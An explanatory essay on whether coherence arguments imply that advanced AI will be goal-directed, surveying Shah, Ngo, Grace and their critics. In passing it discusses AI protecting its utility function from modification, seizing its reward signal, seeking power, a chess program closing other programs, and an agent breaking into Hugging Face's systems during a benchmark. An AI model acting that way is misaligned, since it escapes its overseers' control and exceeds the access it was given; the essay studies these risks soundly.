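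The other axioms matter again when outcomes depend on chance, but Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, noticed that independence doesn't apply when an agent chooses between two actions and its outcomes are whole histories. Independence applies to lotteries that share an outcome, and a history includes the agent's actions. If someone takes an umbrella, the possible outcomes are "umbrella and rain" and "umbrella and no rain". If she doesn't, they are "no umbrella and rain" and "no umbrella and no rain", so the two lotteries have no outcome in common. Property α became vacuous in much the same way when theorists added the menu to the description of each option.

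Hibbard added that agents who violate continuity or independence may change their decisions in unintuitive ways as their probabilities change. Suppose the woman takes her umbrella when the chance of rain is 30% or 50% but leaves it at home when the chance is 40%. No utilities for the four outcomes fit these choices. The expected advantage of taking the umbrella changes linearly with the chance of rain, so if it is positive at 30% and 50%, it must be positive at 40%. The axioms therefore restrict her choices across forecasts, as long as the outcomes stay the same. But if each outcome is a full history, it includes the forecast she saw that morning, so there are twelve outcomes instead of four, and a utility function does fit her choices.

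### Adding the menu and adding the history

Shah later read *Rational preference*, Dreier's 1996 paper, and wrote that it contains basically all the technical content of his own post. Dreier had argued that nobody can reveal intransitive preferences through behaviour. If a woman turns down Y on one occasion and chooses Y on another, the two Ys are at least options at different times, and she may care about the difference. He also thought it misleading to tell people to maximize expected utility, because someone who breaks the axioms has no utility function to maximize and someone who obeys them is already maximizing one. Dreier's remedy, as Shah describes it, was to ask people whether they were treating the options as different, but this doesn't help much with a twitching robot.

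The pair construction attaches the menu to each option, whereas Shah attaches everything that has happened so far. The difference matters when the same menu comes up twice. Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee on Monday and coffee over tea on Tuesday. If only the menu is attached, she faced the same two outcomes on both days, so a theorist has to treat her as indifferent between them. If the history is attached, Tuesday's outcomes differ from Monday's because they include Monday's choice, so she can strictly prefer what she chose each day.

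Under the pair construction, an observer who has seen an agent make a strict choice from a menu can predict what it will choose if the same menu returns. Shah's function doesn't allow even that prediction, because histories only get longer and so none comes up twice in a run. His construction also adds up utility over a series of choices, which caused the problem with the unplugged robot. The pair construction avoids this problem because it scores each menu separately.

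### Three agents without goals

Shah gives three examples of agents that maximize some utility function but don't seem to have goals. One is a robot that constantly twitches. Another always chooses the action that starts with the letter "A". The third follows a policy that assigns a randomly generated action to each possible history. Shah says there is no particular way to exploit any of them.

That seems to hold even for the agent that likes the letter "A". If a trader offers it one terrible deal after another, with the options "accept" and "refuse", it will accept every deal until it has no money left. But it has done badly by its own standards only if it wanted to keep the money, and nothing suggests that it did. Shah made a similar point about himself in a comment. He could give someone unlimited dollars for nothing without violating any theorem, since he might value that person's happiness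 or trust them to spend the money better than he would.

One reader worried that the twitching robot might seize resources so that it could keep twitching. Shah agreed that a superintelligent agent trying to twitch as much as possible would be a threat. But his robot was a random number generator wired to some motors, which isn't trying to do anything. If it breaks down, an observer can say it was maximizing a function that gave utility 1 to breaking at that moment. The utility function is part of the observer's description and has no role in producing the robot's behaviour.

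One objection is that these agents are not intelligent, so they tell us nothing about superintelligent AI. Shah replies that an agent could know how the world will develop and how to change it, yet never act on this knowledge. Looking inside it, we might find a part that predicts the future very accurately but has no effect on what the agent does. If this agent doesn't count as intelligent because intelligence has to include goals, Shah would instead ask whether we should build superintelligent AI at all, since other systems might be as useful without the same risks. He agrees that nobody would build such an agent, but that is a fact about the people who build AI, and the original argument was supposed to rely only on the AI's intelligence.

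Defining an agent's preferences by how it would choose between two histories, given plenty of time to think, doesn't help either. Shah says one could apply that definition to a thermostat or a rock. Anyone who objects that rocks don't choose needs an account of choosing that covers AI systems but leaves out rocks.

### What follows, and what Shah does not claim

Every policy maximizes some utility function, and some policies are not goal-directed. So we cannot infer that an agent has goals just because its behaviour maximizes some utility function. If you think there is a 60% chance that an AI has goals, learning that it maximizes some utility function should not change your estimate, because every AI does.

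If the twitching robot counts as having the goal of twitching exactly as it does, then everything has a goal, and having one is no longer a reason for alarm.

Shah makes an exception for an AI that contains an explicit utility function and works out how to maximize it. He expects such a system to be goal-directed most of the time, because an explicit function has to be relatively simple, and simple functions are particularly likely to produce goal-directed behaviour. By contrast, the function that fits a random policy is usually about as complicated as the policy.

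He then goes through the usual reasons for fearing maximizers. Stephen Omohundro had argued that AI systems will protect their utility functions from modification, but he defined an AI as a system with goals, so he assumed what the coherence argument was supposed to prove. Others warn that a slightly wrong utility function could be catastrophic. Shah answers that if someone mistakenly gives utility 1 to a history in which he stubs his toe, the function is slightly wrong but the only harm is a sore toe. He thinks the warning makes sense for functions that are wrong about something important, such as whether people care if their experiences are real, and he would restate it as a warning about slightly wrong goals. Another worry is that an AI will seize control of its own reward signal. Shah says this worry comes from systems that maximize total reward however they obtain it. He doubts that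 AI has to work this way, though he admits he doesn't know how to avoid the problem reliably.

Shah's argument is compatible with advanced AI having goals. In a follow-up post in January 2019, he gave reasons to expect people to build goal-directed AI by default, including that they want help with their own goals and that reinforcement learning is designed to produce agents that maximize reward. He saw this as a reason to look for alternatives, and in *AI safety without goal-directed behavior* (2019) he suggested that people would find more of them once they stopped thinking of AI as optimizing a single goal.

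A year after the original post, Shah still thought its main argument was sound. He wrote that people will probably build goal-directed agents and that arguments for AI risk may well be right, but that these arguments rest on intuitions, not theorems. He had also come to think that deep reinforcement learning was more likely to produce very capable AI than he had supposed in 2018, so he expected powerful systems to be more goal-directed.

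## What would make expected utility informative about an AI system

Shah's utility function fits any agent because nothing limits what it may reward. It can assign maximum utility to a twitch after one history and zero to the same twitch a second later. Most replies to Shah accept this and add a premise. They limit what utility may depend on, look at more of the agent's behaviour, require the utility function to be simple, or point to some pressure that makes agents consistent.

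### Utility over states

The most common proposal is to let utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how it came about. Suppose a robot flips a light switch once a minute, although it could leave the switch alone. A utility function over histories can reward every flip. But if utility depends only on whether the light is on, a robot that preferred light or darkness would set the switch accordingly and stop. We can therefore infer from the flipping that the robot doesn't care whether the light is on.

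The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined this proposal in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). He imagined an agent that pays $50 to travel from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go on to Berkeley and $50 to return to San Francisco. If the agent cares only about money and which city it is in, it has made a mistake, because it could have stopped in its favourite city and saved the remaining fares. If it cares about whole histories, it may have made no mistake, because it may like round trips. Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose version of the coherence argument Shah was criticizing, had used such a trip as an example of incoherence. Ngo inferred that Yudkowsky didn't mean utility to depend on histories.

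Shah argues that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem works for any set of outcomes, so someone who limits outcomes to states has added an assumption and should explain why an AI would satisfy it. He thinks there may be good explanations, such as people wanting agents with goals. But once he accepts one of those, he already expects the AI to be goal-directed and doesn't need the theorem.

The restriction also rules out ordinary human aims. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years. The world at any single moment contains no reliable record of whether she has succeeded, since records can disappear or be forged. Shah suggested the example of someone who wants to play a great song in full, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing the last note while falsely believing he had played the rest. One could object that the exact state of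 the universe does record everything that has happened, because the laws of physics are reversible. Ngo replies that utility over states then has all the same problems as utility over histories.

Exact states also never repeat. The traveller who gets back to San Francisco is slightly older, remembers the trip and may be sunburned. We have to ignore these differences to say that she has gone in a circle. That amounts to one of Broome's requirements of indifference, that she must not prefer one return to San Francisco to another because of a sunburn. Broome counts only differences that make an outcome better or worse. This test doesn't help much in predicting an AI, which may care about things that aren't good or bad.

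A reader of Ngo's post proposed a different test, under which two histories count as the same outcome unless some optimizing process in our part of the universe would distinguish them. Presumably no such process would distinguish a robot twitching left-right-left from one twitching right-left-right, so no utility function may favour one over the other. Ngo replied that this test relies on facts about which goals to expect, and that coherence arguments add little once we have those facts.

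The test still doesn't exclude the twitching robot, because the robot may value all outcomes equally. Ngo noticed that such an agent can do anything without contradicting itself. He doubts that a superintelligent AI would be indifferent to most of its effects, but a theorist who wants to rule out too much indifference has to specify how much is allowed. The theorist therefore needs one rule that requires indifference between histories that differ only in trivial ways, and another that limits indifference between other histories.

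Beliefs cause a similar problem. An agent that pays for the circular trip may think that a prize awaits anyone who completes it. We see only a limited number of its actions, and Ngo argued that some strange set of initial beliefs will always justify them. We could require the beliefs to be reasonable, but people don't agree on what that means. He concluded that it would be better to stop using formal coherence to predict behaviour and to talk instead about goal-directedness, which is at least openly subjective. He later added that he was no longer confident in his definitions, though he stood by the post's general argument.

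### Utility over later results

A weaker restriction lets utility depend on anything that happens after the agent acts, however long it takes. This allows the author's wish for a thousand years of readers, because those readers come later. One participant in these discussions argued that the case for worrying about AI needs only this restriction. The agent may care about several future moments, or about a total over time. The case fails only if the agent cares more about its immediate actions than about what follows from them.

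An agent that chooses its actions entirely for their later results is already very close to what Shah means by a goal-directed agent. If "coherent" is defined to include choosing this way, goal-directedness follows from coherence only because it was in the definition. The definition would also make someone incoherent for refusing to lie whatever the consequences, even if she is doing exactly what she prefers. The AI systems people build may well choose their actions entirely for later results, but that doesn't follow from their being consistent.

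Researchers in reinforcement learning face a similar choice when they represent an agent's goals as a total of rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* starts from preferences over whole histories and adds an axiom that allows several ways of totalling rewards, such as discounting later ones or averaging them. The axiom makes the assumption explicit, but we would still need a reason to expect an AI to satisfy it.

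### What the agent would have done

One critic told Shah that his argument works less well when we know how the agent would have behaved in other situations, and that in practice we often do. Shah agreed that expected utility maximization is not vacuous in that case. This is puzzling, because his construction starts from the agent's whole policy, which already covers those situations.

No amount of evidence of this kind could contradict the repaired construction. If we tested a robot in a thousand simulated rooms, we would learn more about its policy, but the utility function we build from that policy would fit whatever the robot did.

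Shah's concession makes sense if "counterfactual behaviour" means choices among fixed outcomes, as in the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. If an agent would choose history g over h, h over k, and k over g, no utility function over the three histories fits those choices. But if each history includes the offer the agent faced, the cycle disappears, as it did when theorists added the menu to each option. So evidence about counterfactual behaviour helps only if something limits how finely we describe outcomes.

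With such a limit, expected utility can help a great deal. The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which must find food with limited energy. Suppose it uses three units of energy to get a unit of sugar in one place and passes up equally good sugar that takes one unit in another. It could have had the same sugar for less energy, so no utility function that values both sugar and energy fits its choices. The prediction that bacteria avoid such waste has content because it could turn out to be false.

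Shah accepted this too. He said that for a particular system it is often obvious what the scarce resources are, and we can then learn something from coherence theorems. But he asked how anyone could infer an AI's counterfactual behaviour from its intelligence alone.

### How simple is the utility function?

In December 2019, Ronny Fernandez replied to Shah in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He thought that Shah's argument was technically sound but that it missed an important connection between the axioms and goal-directed behaviour. Shah answered that he had already considered and rejected Fernandez's interpretation of goal-directedness.

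A utility function may be informative about an AI system if it is much shorter than a list of the system's choices. Suppose a robot is in a maze of 100 squares with exactly one route between any two of them. A list of which of four directions it takes from each square needs 2 bits per square, or about 200 bits. If the robot always heads for its charging point, we can name that square in 7 bits and use a route-finding program to work out the directions. The program also takes up space, but we can reuse it for the next maze. If the robot's directions are random, the utility function has to list them all, so it also needs about 200 bits and the route-finding program doesn't help.

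We can test whether a system is an agent by comparing the best model that gives it a goal with the best model that doesn't. The system counts as an agent only if the first model predicts more for its length. Finding a short utility function isn't enough, because a rule that doesn't mention utility may be just as short. For example, Shah's agent that always chooses the action starting with "A" maximizes a very short utility function, but "choose the action starting with A" is equally short. The result of the comparison depends somewhat on the language in which we write the models, though this matters less as we collect more data.

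A co-author of Leike's, who had corrected Shah's construction, argued that physics already forces AI systems to be fairly simple. A policy with an unrelated action for every history would need a lookup table larger than the universe. If an agent can make ten different observations at each step, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of observations after 100 steps, while the observable universe has about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Shah replied that one could still build the randomly twitching robot. The limit on size rules out most policies, but it still allows many other pointless ones, such as a short program that scrambles the history by a fixed formula and twitches left or right depending on the result.

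We may also be able to predict less from a simple goal than people fear. One reader pointed out that chess programs had become superhuman without trying to shut down other programs to get more computing power. Another described how a chess program might learn to do so by accident. When a computer runs out of memory, the operating system may close other programs. A chess program that learns how widely to search could therefore learn to search very widely early on, because this would free memory and improve its play later. It would need no information about the other programs. Whether this happens depends on how the programmers manage memory, which we can't infer from the goal of winning at chess.

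We could ask what most utility functions would have an agent do, instead of asking for a simple one. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to a hall with three rooms, and the agent must end up in one of the four. If the rooms' utilities are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each room is equally likely to be the best, so the agent chooses the hall three times out of four. A researcher who commented under Shah's post had proved more general results of this kind. For most reward functions over states, a sufficiently farsighted agent tends to steer towards futures that give it access to more final states. He agreed that twitching is the best policy for some reward functions, but these are unusual.

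This argument also needs a restriction on outcomes. Suppose utility attaches to whole histories of a fixed length, and the agent always has two actions available, even if all it can do once in a room is twitch left or right. Then half of all histories begin with each door, and a random utility function is equally likely to favour either one. The researcher also acknowledged that the reward functions people give to AI systems may not resemble random draws.

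### Pressure to become consistent

Yudkowsky's own argument was about the process that produces an agent. In the version Ngo quotes, violations of coherence lead to destructive behaviour, so strong enough optimization should remove any that are easy to detect. Yudkowsky distinguished being highly optimized from being intelligent. He gave a 75% probability that any AI powerful enough to matter for humanity's survival will have been under strong, general optimization pressure. Shah said he didn't know what "optimized" meant here, because even a standard algorithm for finding the shortest route is highly optimized.

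Grace gives a fuller account of this pressure. She accepts that any behaviour is compatible with maximizing some utility function, but says this doesn't make every behaviour equally likely. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can find a function that fits it. She compares two couples in parked cars, one happy to stay there and the other unable to agree on whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. The cars behave identically, but the second will probably drive off once its couple stops arguing.

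Her example of an AI is Assistant-Bot, which agrees to a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades for $7 to add morning classes, and then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 a week for a more limited membership than the one it first accepted for $5. It may have wanted exactly this series of deals. But if it wants its user to have money and a good membership, and only weighs the two differently from one offer to the next, it has a reason to change. Its makers have a similar reason to change it, and more consistent competitors may do better.

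Grace thinks such changes will usually make an agent more goal-directed. If it trades a red ball for anywhere between ten and fifteen blue ones, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop a desire for one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or for something unrelated. With a fixed rate it wastes less, so it gets more of what it wanted. She doesn't claim to know how strong this pressure is, and humans still make Allais's choices after having hundreds of thousands of years to become coherent.

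In the comments under Grace's post, she and Shah found that they mostly agreed. She distinguished having goals weakly, meaning having some drive towards something at least sometimes, from pursuing outcomes consistently and effectively. Shah agreed that pressure towards coherence can move an agent from the first to the second, though he too was unsure how strong the pressure is. He had been disputing an earlier step, from being intelligent to having goals even weakly. He thought a superintelligent expert system might not care about anything, and he questioned whether the language model GPT-3 did. Grace then wrote a summary for her research project, AI Impacts, which Shah said looked good to him. *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) says that there is some pressure towards coherence, and arguably towards goal-directedness, in systems that are already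 minimally goal-directed.

Ngo was less satisfied, because Grace's argument depends on preferences inside the agent, but she defines a preference as a tendency to produce certain behaviour. He compared utility to the health points of characters in computer games, who die when their points reach zero. Health points are clearly related to health, and one could prove theorems about them, but nobody knows how many a real person has. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that it would be a great advance to discover that doctors should assign health points when deciding whom to treat first. Ngo agreed that this could be useful, but said that nobody should design an artificial liver by trying to give it as many health points as possible. Similarly, utility may help us describe an AI's choices without helping us much to build one.

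### Training on results

In a recent comment on Shah's post, a critic argued that training should remove any preference for histories that contain circular trades, because reinforcement learning usually grades a model on later outcomes. On this view, a model that falls for a money pump will get a worse grade than one that keeps its money. As evidence, the critic mentioned Hugging Face, apparently meaning the incident in which an agent broke into that company's systems while working on a cybersecurity benchmark. *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes this incident.

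Another commenter replied that the argument for danger combines two claims, that an AI will care about outcomes and that a very capable AI that cares about outcomes will do dangerous things. Training on outcomes is a good reason to believe the first claim, and this commenter strongly expected future AI systems to care almost exclusively about outcomes. But coherence alone doesn't provide that reason. Since no theorem guarantees the first claim, there may be room to build AI that cares about other things.

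This seems right, and training is probably the most useful of the added premises, because developers can find out what they are rewarding. But training removes only preferences that lower the model's score. A grader that looks only at the finished work won't penalize a model for twitching left before it starts, and circular trades may also survive if the grader doesn't count money.

People may also choose AI with goals because they need it. One reviewer of Shah's post thought that defending humanity against dangerous AI would take sophisticated long-term plans, and that being able to make such plans is almost by definition goal-directed. Shah gave Google Maps as an example of a system that plans without seeking power. The reviewer answered that Google Maps uses a model of the world that people gave it, whereas a generally intelligent planner would build its own, and any sufficiently sophisticated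 model would include the fact that power is useful. Nor would it help to hand the plans to a human who followed them without understanding them. But a planner may have a model that includes this fact and still not seek power, and Shah and the reviewer did not settle whether people can build such a planner.

### Avoiding losses without a utility function

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't imply that an agent that violates its axioms will lose anything. It therefore doesn't establish the assumption, made in most of this debate, that an agent must maximize expected utility to avoid dominated strategies.

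Suppose an agent prefers a piano and $10 to the piano alone, but can't rank either option against a boat. It can't be indifferent in both comparisons, because transitivity would then make it indifferent to the $10 as well. Its preferences are therefore incomplete, and no utility function represents them. If it starts with the piano and $10, it might trade them for the boat and then trade the boat for the piano alone, losing $10. It can avoid this by never accepting anything it ranks below something it has already given up. It then keeps the boat, which it doesn't rank below anything it could have had.
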